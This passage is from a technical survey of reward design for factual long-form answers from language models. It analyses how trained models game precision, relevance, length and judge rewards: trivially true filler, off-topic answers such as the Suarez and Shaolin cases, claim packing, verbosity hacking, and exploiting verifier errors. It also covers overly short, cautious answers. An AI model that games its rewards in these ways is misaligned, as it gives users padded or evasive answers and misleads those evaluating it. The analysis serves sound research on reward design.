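It is less clear whether the detail term caused the changes seen after it was added at w = 0.01. For an answer with 30 true claims out of 40, one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 and the detail term by only 0.0003. Detail rose at this weight both with and without the relevance term, but each setting has only one published run, so chance may explain part of the increase.

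The study also compares its main model, trained with GRPO, with one trained by DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. The DPO model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The training algorithm may not explain this gap, because only the main model had a reward for relevance. A model trained with GRPO on precision alone is a closer comparison, and its win rate was also below 50%.

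### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

In an ablation by Chen and colleagues, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although they write that a model trained only for factuality learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Answers did get shorter earlier, when they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers and supported claims fell to 17.5. If the precision-only run started from that fine-tuned model, as the main run did, reinforcement learning raised the number of supported claims by about 70%.

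The 1 in the denominator of S/(T + 1) is part of the reason, since it favours longer answers and gives a refusal no reward. But it has little effect on answers of ordinary length. The fine-tuned model made about 31 claims per answer with a precision of 55.9%. At that precision, making 40 claims instead would raise the reward by only 0.004, whereas the improvement in precision from training raised it by about 0.14.

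Filler could account for more of the increase, since it raises precision too. The win rate fell from 51.0% after fine-tuning to 43.5% after training on precision alone, which would make sense if many of the new claims were irrelevant. But the model may also have learned to state more of what it knew, as it did about Bellevue. The prompt for the fine-tuning answers also asked for "as many specific details and examples as possible", which may have encouraged detail. The published figures don't separate these causes.

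### How much filler the relevance term can outweigh

The relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so a model can make up for losing it by adding enough filler. If padding made the earlier answer, with 30 true claims out of 40, lose the judge's preference, a model with no detail term would have to add 25 claims that were certain to be true before the gain in precision outweighed the loss. With the detail term at w = 0.1, 14 would be enough, which may help explain why the win rate fell at that setting.

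This protection is much weaker on obscure subjects. If only 5 of an answer's 20 claims are true, adding four filler claims that are certain to be true is enough to outweigh the lost bonus. The net gain from filler is therefore largest on questions that the model answers least accurately.

Amatya and colleagues reran the Meta recipe on a small budget, at first without the relevance term, and found answers much like the one about Wildes. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their model wrote that it might have no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China (0.84), and when asked about Alexandre Hohagen, it gave the origins of his first name and surname (0.75).

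Adding the relevance term wouldn't reverse the ranking in the Suarez case. A biography with 30 true claims out of 40 would score 0.83 even with the full bonus. If the model had only said that it knew nothing about Suarez, it would have scored 0 for precision, so it earns more reward by admitting ignorance and then discussing something else at length.

### Dilution in a medical model

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical language model, describes the same problem in a reward that penalizes errors:

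R = task score − α × (unsupported claims / all claims)

The task score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The penalty depends on the fraction of claims that are incorrect, which is 1 minus precision, and α sets its size. Padding an answer with trivial truths lowers this fraction, an effect the paper calls "redundancy-induced dilution". The paper also warns that a strict penalty can produce short, overcautious answers.

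One of its remedies is to weight the claims. Software groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so a true claim rephrased five times counts only once. The penalty is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. The team intends this to penalize an error in a diagnosis more than one in a passing remark.

However, the printed formula sets a claim's weight to its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which doesn't measure its importance to the patient's question. Every claim comes from some sentence in the answer, so even an irrelevant claim can get a high weight. A claim that fills a simple sentence may even outweigh one of several claims in a long diagnostic sentence. Suppose 4 of an answer's 20 claims are unsupported, and the model adds 20 harmless, true claims about rest and drinking water. If the added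 claims had weights of 0.9 and the original claims 0.7, the penalty would fall from 0.20 to 0.09, slightly lower than the 0.10 it would reach without weights. Grouping should limit repetition, but these weights don't prevent varied filler from diluting the penalty.

The other remedy is a gate that ties the penalty to success at the task:

R = task score − g × weighted penalty

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85)))

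The coefficient g is below 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. The team wants the model to learn the task before the factual penalty constrains it. The formula also limits the reward for filler, because accuracy only avoids a deduction and never adds to the task score. A fully accurate lecture on immigration law with a task score of 0.2 would receive 0.2, whereas S/(T + 1) could give it more than 0.9.

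But the gate applies almost no factual penalty to weak answers, and it can lower the reward when an answer improves. If the weighted penalty is 0.20, raising the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total reward from about 0.785 to 0.715, because most of the penalty kicks in between those scores. Whenever the weighted penalty is above 0.08, there is some range of task scores where a better answer gets a lower reward. Before the team added its factual reward, about 8% of the model's claims on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, were refuted or uncertain, so many answers could have had penalties above 0.08.

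In the team's tests, the combined method reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, compared with a version trained without it. The HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate training comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but badly damaged task performance.

These experiments tested the weights and the gate together, and the report gives no before-and-after count of claims per answer. They are good evidence that the combination avoids overcaution, but they don't establish that the weights prevent dilution. The rubric may help prevent it. The team writes new criteria to target faults in the model's own high-scoring answers, adds them after human experts review them, and retires a criterion once the model consistently meets it.

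### What counts as relevant

The simplest test of relevance is whether a claim is about the subject of the question. Two members of Amatya's team used a written rule of this kind to audit 300 claims. In a biography, any fact about the person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy counted as relevant. A claim was irrelevant if it was mainly about something else, added detail that the prompt hadn't asked for, or commented on the answer itself. When unsure, the annotators had to choose "irrelevant".

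The two annotators gave the same label to 84% of the claims they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims a language model had marked relevant but only 55% of those it had marked irrelevant. A reward that dropped every claim the model marked irrelevant would therefore discard many relevant claims.

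The rule also penalizes useful advice that the user didn't request. *Eat Your Precision* describes a user who had coughed all winter, recovered for a couple of months, and then started coughing again. The user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The trained model answered both questions, then advised seeing a doctor if the cough lasted more than eight weeks or came with fever or blood. The user hadn't asked when to see a doctor, but after a winter of coughing, that may be the most important part of the answer.

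Other material is useful only in small amounts. One sentence on deportation law could help a reader understand Wildes's career, but 30 would obscure it. When Amatya and colleagues' model could generate little about Rangi Te Kanawa, its response suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. The suggestion was reasonable, but the response then gave the soprano's biography.

A claim can also be about the right person and still add nothing. In an answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore gave separate credit for saying that she was a community leader, for saying that she was an activist, and for nearly repeating one of these claims. A check for whether claims are about her would accept all three.

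One definition that fits these cases is that a claim is relevant if leaving it out would make the answer less useful to the person who asked, given everything else the answer says. By this standard, the advice to see a doctor is relevant, while the second mention of Bellevue's address is filler. But a claim's relevance can change with the surrounding text, so a program can't judge it by checking each claim in isolation.

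*Eat Your Precision* comes fairly close to this definition by judging each sentence-sized unit of an answer against a rubric. Each criterion carries one point of credit, split equally among the units that address it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. A judge model sets the minimum credit a unit needs to count as necessary, and separately marks each unit as correct or incorrect. The reward combines the share of units that pass both tests with the share of the rubric that the answer covers.

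With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, this reward produced answers 62% shorter than a reward for rubric coverage alone. The share of units that were both necessary and correct rose from 25.5% to 53.2%, while coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. The win rate over the original model rose from 3.1% to 68.0%. Necessity was harder to judge than factual correctness. The training judge's decisions correlated with the majority view of three stronger models at 0.53 on necessity and 0.70 on factual correctness. The method also depends on what the rubric includes, so the advice about the cough is rewarded only if some criterion calls for it.

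A reward could instead estimate a fact's importance from several reference answers. *MAD-Fact* (2025), an evaluation method, has several strong models answer the same question and gives a fact more weight the more of them mention it. This would give little weight to general remarks about garden designers in a biography of Suarez, provided the other models stayed on the subject, but it would also give little weight to a vital warning that only one model included.

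## Length penalties

Guesses and filler both make answers longer, so penalizing length may reduce both. Developers usually measure length in tokens, but two answers with the same number of tokens can differ in how many claims they make and in information density, here the number of supported claims per 100 tokens. The table shows three hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported per 100 tokens |
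|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Packed | 400 | 40 | 25 | 0.63 | 6.25 |
| Vague | 400 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A length penalty treats all three alike. Rewarding density instead would favour the packed answer, despite its 15 false claims.

### The penalty in KLCF

Li and colleagues added a penalty to KLCF that depends only on L, the number of tokens in the final answer without the model's written reasoning:

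- 0 if L is at most 850
- (850 − L)/1,198 if L is between 850 and 2,048
- −1 if L is above 2,048

The penalty therefore falls linearly from 0 to −1 over 1,198 tokens. It is about −0.13 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.5 for one of 1,449 tokens. At the chosen recall weight of 1/4, covering the whole checklist adds only 0.25, half of what an answer of 1,449 tokens loses. At 2,048 tokens, the penalty cancels even a perfect score on all three factual rewards, whose weights add up to 1.

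The length penalty applies only beyond 850 tokens, so it doesn't change the incentive to guess in shorter responses. On a checklist of 11 items, stating one more item correctly adds about 0.023 to the reward through recall. This offsets the penalty for 27 tokens beyond the threshold, or about one sentence.

During training, the model's responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, while the average penalty stayed near zero. Li and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing both endless growth and overly short answers. It can't prevent short answers, because the formula doesn't penalize them. It may well have limited growth, since some answers could exceed 850 tokens even when the average was 700. But Li and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown. Chen and colleagues at Meta used a reward with no length penalty, and their model's answers still stopped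 growing after lengthening sharply early in training.

### Combining a penalty with other rewards

With a recall reward, a length penalty limits how much the model writes but doesn't determine which claims it leaves out. In the earlier example, the model's first claim is 95% likely to be true, its second 94%, and so on. Rewarded for the number of supported claims, it would write 95 claims, about 49 of them false. A strict limit of 800 tokens would leave room for 40 claims of 20 tokens each. If the model kept its most reliable claims, about 30 would be true and 10 false. A model whose claims each have a 30% chance of being true would also fill the space, with about 12 true claims and 28 false ones. The limit would reduce its errors but not raise its precision.

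A model can also fit more claims under the limit by packing several into each sentence. "Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw. She was born in 1867." takes 15 words, while "The physicist Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" makes the same three claims in ten. Packing makes true claims more concise but also leaves room for guesses. At ten tokens per claim, the 800-token limit would allow 80 claims, and the first model would write about 44 true and 36 false ones.

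KLCF's penalty creates a similar incentive beyond 850 tokens. Leaving aside the other two factual rewards, a 20-token claim is worth adding only if it has at least a 73% chance of covering a missing checklist item, compared with 37% for a 10-token claim. Li and colleagues don't report claims per token during training, so it isn't known whether their model learned to fit more claims into fewer tokens.

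A precision reward already pushes a model to write less, and a length penalty adds to that pressure. Under S/(T + 1), the first model would write 13 claims and could expect 11.6 to be true. If a penalty as steep as KLCF's began at the first token, the model would write only six 20-token claims and could expect 5.6 to be true. KLCF avoids this for answers of ordinary length because its penalty starts only after 850 tokens.

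A minimum length ruled out only the most extreme shortening in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Peking University and Xiaomi team. The researchers trained two models with an all-or-nothing factual reward. In early runs, one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, shortened its answers sharply within a few steps. The team therefore gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short for a meaningful check of its facts. Even with this penalty, the average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6 for the Llama model and from 16.0 to 11.7 for the other model, Qwen3-4B.

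Rewarding the number of claims directly can preserve more detail. In one comparison run, Li and colleagues added a claim-count reward to the FActScore reward. Compared with FActScore alone, this raised recall on LongFact from 0.406 to 0.652 and lowered precision from 0.780 to 0.757. Precision fell more on LongWiki, from 0.647 to 0.568.

A quality reward often works against a length penalty, because preference models and judges tend to favour longer answers. In KLCF, the preference model's score rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 during training. With a weight of 0.1, that added 0.07 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty on about 84 tokens beyond the 850-token threshold. The penalty therefore soon outweighs the quality reward once answers pass the threshold, but shorter answers aren't penalised for length.

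This pull towards length is easier to see in *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions. One version of the reward included a term that kept answers close in length to reference answers, which averaged 97 tokens. Without that term, Qwen3-8B's average length rose from 97 to 149 tokens and its benchmark score from 48.6 to 67.0. The paper calls this verbosity hacking. However, some of the extra text may have improved the instructions, and these figures don't distinguish that improvement from a bias towards length.

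Quality rewards can lengthen or shorten answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training with a preference model on chat prompts raised the average length on AlpacaEval from 668 to 729 tokens, but doing so on mathematics prompts lowered it to 400.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a length penalty on the factuality of long answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without a length penalty, but only in terms of length. Without the penalty, answers grew rapidly while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

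The closest experiment is on image captions. In *BalCapRL*, a study from Apple, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for precision, recall and language quality. The precision reward was the share of a caption's claims that were true and described something a person could point to in the image. The recall reward was the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covered. The language reward was a judge model's score for the quality of the caption's language. A caption lost the language reward if its length fell outside a set range relative to the reference.

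The table shows the results of changing that range. DCScore measures correctness and completeness together. CapArena compares captions in pairs, and higher scores are better.

| Allowed length, as a multiple of the reference | Average length | DCScore | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 131 | 43.3 | −34.0 |
| No limits | 81 | 39.0 | −32.5 |
| 0 to 3 | 80 | 39.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 46.1 | −17.7 |
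| 0.5 to 2 | 203 | 52.0 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 313 | 54.0 | −62.7 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 322 | 55.4 | −54.0 |

Without length limits, the captions became shorter even though the reward included recall. An upper limit alone made almost no difference, because the captions were already well below it. Adding a lower limit reversed the shortening. Raising the upper limit then produced longer captions with better DCScores, but the CapArena score fell sharply beyond twice the reference length.

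The language reward may have led the model to shorten its captions, although Ye and colleagues suggest that the model did so to avoid errors. When they removed that reward, which also disabled the length limits, the average length rose to 375, so precision and recall alone favoured long captions. The language judge's instructions penalized unnecessary detail and sentences that "pack too many ideas" together. Such instructions could also discourage claim packing in written answers.

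Average length doesn't fully explain the scores either. When the team replaced the all-or-nothing limits with a penalty that grew linearly outside the permitted range, average caption length was 90, close to the 81 without limits, yet DCScore was 52.7 instead of 39.0. Because DCScore combines correctness with completeness, it can't show how much of this gain came from fewer errors. Captioning also differs from writing a biography from memory, since the model is given the image.

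### Length effects in the training algorithm

Some training algorithms affect answer length even when the reward has no length term. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this creates a bias. Short answers that score above the group's average get a stronger push per token, and long answers that score below it get a weaker penalty per token, so training does less to discourage long, bad answers.

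If each claim takes 20 tokens in the earlier group of answers with 5, 20 and 60 claims, the shortest answer has 100 tokens and the longest has 1,200. With precision as the reward, their advantages are +1.16 and −1.28. GRPO divides each advantage by the answer's length, so the push towards each token of the short answer is about 11 times as strong as the push against each token of the long one. Training strongly encourages the short answer but does little to discourage the long answer's 35 false claims. If the reward is the number of supported claims, the signs reverse, and training pushes strongly against the short answer and weakly towards the long one.

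Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. They tested it on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as improvements in the reward slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them.

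Two other studies support this account. In *R²PO* (2026), which tested only 100 school mathematics problems, GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

But removing the averaging doesn't guarantee a stable length. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that responses kept growing longer with a token-level loss, which its authors argue gives longer responses more credit. Raising the maximum response length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward.

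In the two main factuality studies, Li and colleagues include the division by length in their printed objective, while Chen and colleagues use the Dr. GRPO version. This may partly explain why their models' answers changed in different ways, but neither team compared the two versions.

DPO has a related problem. If the more accurate answer in most of its training pairs is also the shorter one, the model can learn to write less instead of learning to avoid errors. Chen and colleagues therefore required the better answer in each pair to be within 10% of the worse one's length and to have a precision more than 0.1 higher. From ten answers to each question, they chose the eligible pair with the largest difference in precision, which gave about 3,700 pairs.

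DPO on these pairs raised the number of supported claims per answer, so matching the lengths may have helped preserve detail. However, the model's low win rate showed that it didn't preserve overall quality. Answers of similar length can also contain different numbers of claims. A 500-token answer with 9 true claims out of 10 could be preferred over one of similar length with 18 out of 30, which would teach the model to be vague.

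Chen and colleagues say that matching lengths helped but give no results for pairs with unmatched lengths. Li and colleagues paired the answers with the highest and lowest FActScores and mention no length requirement. After DPO on these pairs, LongFact recall went from 0.403 to 0.407, so the model didn't become less detailed. But precision rose only from 0.760 to 0.765, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a length effect.

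## Quality rewards from preference models and judges

Claim counts and length limits do not measure whether an answer is readable, stays on its subject or follows the user's instructions, so many developers add a quality reward that rates the answer as a whole. Li and colleagues include such a term in their formula for an ideal answer, alongside recall and precision. However, the models that do the rating tend to favour long, elaborate answers, so a quality reward can reinforce a recall reward and work against a precision reward.

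### Three forms of quality reward

The oldest form is a trained preference model. People, or sometimes another model, choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to give each answer a score R that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

probability that answer 1 wins = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning. Li and colleagues use a small preference model called Skywork-Reward-V2, with one billion parameters, and give its score a weight of 0.1. They start from a model without chat training and consider the usual KL penalty unsuitable there, so they need something else to keep the text readable.

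A general language model can also act as a judge and compare the new answer with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues at Meta do this in their relevance term, which adds a fixed bonus for a win and nothing for a loss. Once an answer wins reliably, improving it further does not increase this bonus.

Alternatively, the judge can score each answer separately, for instance from 0 to 10. This needs no reference answer and distinguishes more levels of quality, but each addition that the judge rates favorably can raise the reward further, up to the maximum score.

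A judge can detect from the text alone that an answer is off topic or ignores an instruction, but it needs evidence or accurate recall to recognise an invented date. The Meta team rejects a judge as the main factual reward for this reason, arguing that even the best models can't reliably check long answers because those models also hallucinate. The team's own judge is the model that training started from, so it probably gets many of the same facts wrong as the trained model.

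### Length bias in preference models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from preference training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). To separate length from other qualities, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and, within each bin, compared rewards before and after training. They also trained models on a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length.

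| Preferences | Tokens before / after | Reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, preference model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 / 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 / 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 / 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the reward gain came from writing longer answers. The preference data was much less biased toward length, with the longer answer winning only 55.7% of the time. But most of these choices were hard for the preference model to predict, and it relied heavily on the minority of easy examples in which length gave the right answer. Among eight answers to the same question, its score correlated with length at 0.72.

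Training on length alone must have changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the model trained this way wrote only 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained on preferences, yet it won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of just 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the length-only model towards more descriptive text. Without that penalty, its win rate fell to 53%.

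Their remedies had mixed results. When the team balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the model wrote shorter answers, which beat the standard method's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the preference model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, and on RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation with length. These are small models from 2023, and the team didn't check whether the added text was true.

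Even a slight length bias can weaken a precision reward. Suppose the quality reward adds b for every extra claim, true or false. The break-even probability for a new claim then falls from S/T to

p* = S/T − b × (T + 1)

Suppose the reward is precision plus a bias of b per claim. In an answer with 30 true claims out of 40, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being true is above 0.75 with no bias, about 0.55 with b = 0.005, and 0.34 with b = 0.01. The bias matters more in long answers because each new claim changes precision less.

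KLCF's figures allow a rough estimate of b. During training, the preference score rose by about 0.7 while responses grew by about 600 tokens, or 30 claims of 20 tokens each. If length caused the whole rise, which is unlikely, each claim added about 0.0023 to the reward, given the preference score's weight of 0.1. Because truthfulness has a weight of only 1/2 in KLCF, this bonus would lower the break-even probability for a claim outside the checklist from 0.75 to about 0.56. The preference reward's actual effect is unknown because Li and colleagues don't report runs that differ only in this term.

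### Training on a judge's score alone

In one of the Binary RAR experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with only a quality reward, which was a judge's rating of each answer from 0 to 10. The share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 76.2% to 80.4% on biographies and from 47.6% to 50.3% on WildHallucinations, raising the average from 61.9% to 65.4%. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. The increases are modest and come from single runs, but both models got worse on both tests.

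The judge's reward did little for quality either. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score barely moved, from 54.7 to 55.0 for the larger model and from 41.7 to 42.3 for the smaller. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 87.2 to 82.2 for the larger model and from 86.1 to 74.3 for the smaller, even though developers add a general quality reward partly to protect instruction following.

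One of the team's examples suggests why accuracy suffered. They had the judge score an answer containing a factual error and a corrected version of the same answer. The correction raised the score by only 0.1, and the team concluded that the judge gave more weight to comprehensive coverage than to accuracy.

A small reward for correctness would still help if nothing else varied, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. But suppose another paragraph of detail raises the score by 0.2 and an error in it lowers the score by 0.1. Adding the paragraph then raises the score overall even if it is certain to contain the error, so its break-even probability is zero. Short answers leave little room for such elaboration. On short questions, the judge-trained models gave slightly fewer wrong answers than before, with the rate for Qwen3-8B falling from 60.6% to 58.4%.

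### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

An older alternative is to score different aspects of quality separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. They trained a reward model for each kind of fault and used all three to train T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from supplied passages.

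The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons. The factual model gives +1 or −1 to each whole sentence, and the completeness model scores the entire answer. The standard weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

These narrower judgments were easier to learn than overall preference. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while a model trained on overall preferences did so in 57.2%. Training on the overall preferences reduced factual errors but increased irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Annotators preferred the model trained with three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

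Wu and colleagues also produced short, medium and long versions of their model by changing only the weight on relevance and keeping the weight on completeness at 0.3. The scores below come from the reward models themselves.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
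| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The weights explain much of this pattern. Leaving aside completeness and the KL penalty, a two-part sentence that is accurate but irrelevant adds 0.5 to the reward for accuracy and subtracts the relevance weight twice. It lowers the reward by 0.1 at a relevance weight of 0.3 but raises it by 0.1 at 0.2, so at the lower weight a model can increase its reward by copying loosely related material from the passages. A two-part sentence that is relevant but false has the opposite effect, raising the reward by 0.1 at a weight of 0.3 and lowering it by 0.1 at 0.2.

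The only test of the completeness reward was to remove it. Average answer length then fell from 102 to 94, the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12, and the share of sentences judged factual from 82.5% to 79.9%, so rewarding completeness seems to have helped accuracy a little. A recall reward tends to reduce accuracy when a model writes from memory, but here the model had the source passages and could add detail by copying. When the relevance reward was removed, the model did copy large amounts of text, and the average length rose to 179.

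The experiment therefore supports splitting quality into parts, but it can't show how much weight completeness should have when the model must supply the facts itself.

### Paying for style only when an answer is faithful

The previous rewards add quality to accuracy, so a high enough score for one can make up for a low score for the other. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, a study from Huawei, make the writing reward conditional on faithfulness to a source document:

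- 1 + W if the reward model finds no unsupported passage
- −(length of unsupported passages / length of answer) if it finds any

W is a writing score based on comparing the answer with a reference answer on criteria including helpfulness, conciseness and creativity. The same reward model produces this score and detects unsupported material. The team trained it from Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly judging whether a text contained unsupported passages, for locating the passages that people had marked as unsupported, and for choosing the preferred answer from pairs of creative answers with known preferences.

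The condition can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a plain answer has a 90% chance of being free of unsupported passages and a writing score of 0.3. An elaborate answer has a 60% chance and a writing score of 0.8, and any unsupported passages make up 5% of the text. Averaging the two rewards gives the plain answer about 0.60 and the elaborate one 0.69. With the condition, their expected rewards are about 1.17 and 1.06, so the plain answer ranks first.

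Yu and colleagues also reduced the share of creative-writing prompts in the training data from 95% at the start to 5% at the end, replacing them with summarisation and question answering. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns give the percentage of answers with unsupported material, and the last two give Arena-Hard scores, where higher is better.

| Training | Summaries | Question answering | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
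|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on writing alone more than tripled the share of unfaithful summaries, although it used no summarisation prompts. The summaries also grew longer throughout training, but unfaithful answers to questions became slightly less common. Training on faithfulness alone made summaries short and cautious and lowered both writing scores.

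HARPO improved on the untrained model in all four columns, as it did for the other four models the team tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. But the conditional reward doesn't explain the whole result, because HARPO's low rate of unfaithful summaries also depends heavily on ending training with the tasks that demand faithfulness. When the team kept the conditional reward but mixed the tasks in fixed proportions, 4.09% of summaries were unfaithful, no better than with a simple average of the rewards. When training moved from faithful tasks to creative ones, the rate was 9.64%, worse than before training, although the creative-writing score was higher, at 34.30.

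Yu and colleagues also measured these rates with the same reward model they used in training. On a separate set of summaries with human labels, it detected only 61% of those with unsupported material, so a model could lower its measured rate by making errors that the reward model misses. They ran each experiment once. Their tests measure agreement with a supplied document, so they don't show whether the method would work for biographies written from memory.

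### How many false claims a quality reward can outweigh

Meta's relevance term is a simpler safeguard because its small weight limits how much reward a win can add. At a weight of 0.1, it brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss of precision.

Even with a bonus of only 0.1 for a win, inventing details can still raise the total reward. An answer with 30 true claims out of 40 scores 0.73 on Meta's precision term, S/(T + 1). If adding invented details turns a loss into a win, the bonus exceeds the drop in precision for up to six of them. If only 5 of 20 claims are true, the limit rises to fifteen, because each added false claim lowers precision by less when it is already low. A bonus of 1 would exceed the drop from any number of false claims.

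A judge's preference for detail can be useful or harmful, depending on which reward it is combined with. A precision reward gives a model an incentive to write too little or to pad its answer with safe but irrelevant claims, and a judge can detect both faults without checking facts. A recall reward already gives the model an incentive to elaborate, and the judge may add to it. GPT-4.1, instructed to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness, strongly preferred the answers from KLCF's checklist-only run even though their precision had fallen.

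A judge's preference for detail also depends on which answers it is comparing. In the experiments at Peking University and Xiaomi, a judge asked to pick the more informative answer apparently kept choosing short, accurate answers over long ones full of made-up claims. Clearer instructions may also help, as with the captioning judge that penalised unnecessary detail.

HARPO's condition would prevent a style bonus from offsetting any error that the reward model detects. But few long answers on obscure subjects are flawless, so the model being trained would seldom receive the bonus there, and its surest way to get it would be to write less.

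## Verifier errors and independent tests of the published gains

A reward can penalise only the errors its verifier detects. The break-even probabilities above assume a perfect verifier, but a real one sometimes accepts a false claim, for example because the search returned a page about someone else with the same name. It also sometimes rejects a true claim because the search returned nothing useful. Accepting false claims encourages a model to include claims it is unsure of, while rejecting true ones encourages it to leave out claims that are hard to verify by search.

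### How each kind of error changes the incentive

Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of false claims and rejects a share r of true ones. A claim with probability p of being true then counts as supported with probability

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With a reward of +1 for each claim the verifier accepts as supported and −1 for each claim it rejects, adding a claim raises the expected reward when s, the probability that the verifier accepts it, is above 0.5. With a perfect verifier, s equals p, the probability that the claim is true, so the threshold for p is also 0.5. That threshold falls to 0.375 if the verifier accepts 20% of false claims, and rises to 0.625 if it instead rejects 20% of true claims. If the penalty for a rejected claim is 4 and the verifier rejects 20% of true claims, adding a claim lowers the expected reward unless the claim is certain to be true.

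Plain precision is less sensitive to uniform verifier errors. If the error rates are the same for every claim, they affect existing and new claims equally, so the break-even probability for adding a claim is still the average probability that the existing claims are true. A precision reward goes wrong when the verifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of claims than on others.

If an answer has a measured precision of 0.75, adding a claim with a lower chance of counting as supported reduces the expected reward. A little-known fact that is 95% likely to be true has only a 57% chance if the search can document 60% of such facts, so adding it lowers the reward. Adding a famous fact that is 85% likely to be true and always documented raises it. Training therefore pushes answers towards famous facts even when the model is surer of the obscure ones. Wrong acceptances favour plausible invention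 instead. If the verifier accepts half of all invented details that sound right, such as a believable university for a politician, a detail that is 60% likely to be true has an 80% chance of counting as supported, so adding it raises the expected reward.

Most research on verifier errors uses tasks with a single checkable result, such as mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this work, concludes that the harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly delay learning, whereas wrong acceptances that the model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. For verifiers of equal overall quality, wrong acceptances also do more harm than wrong rejections.

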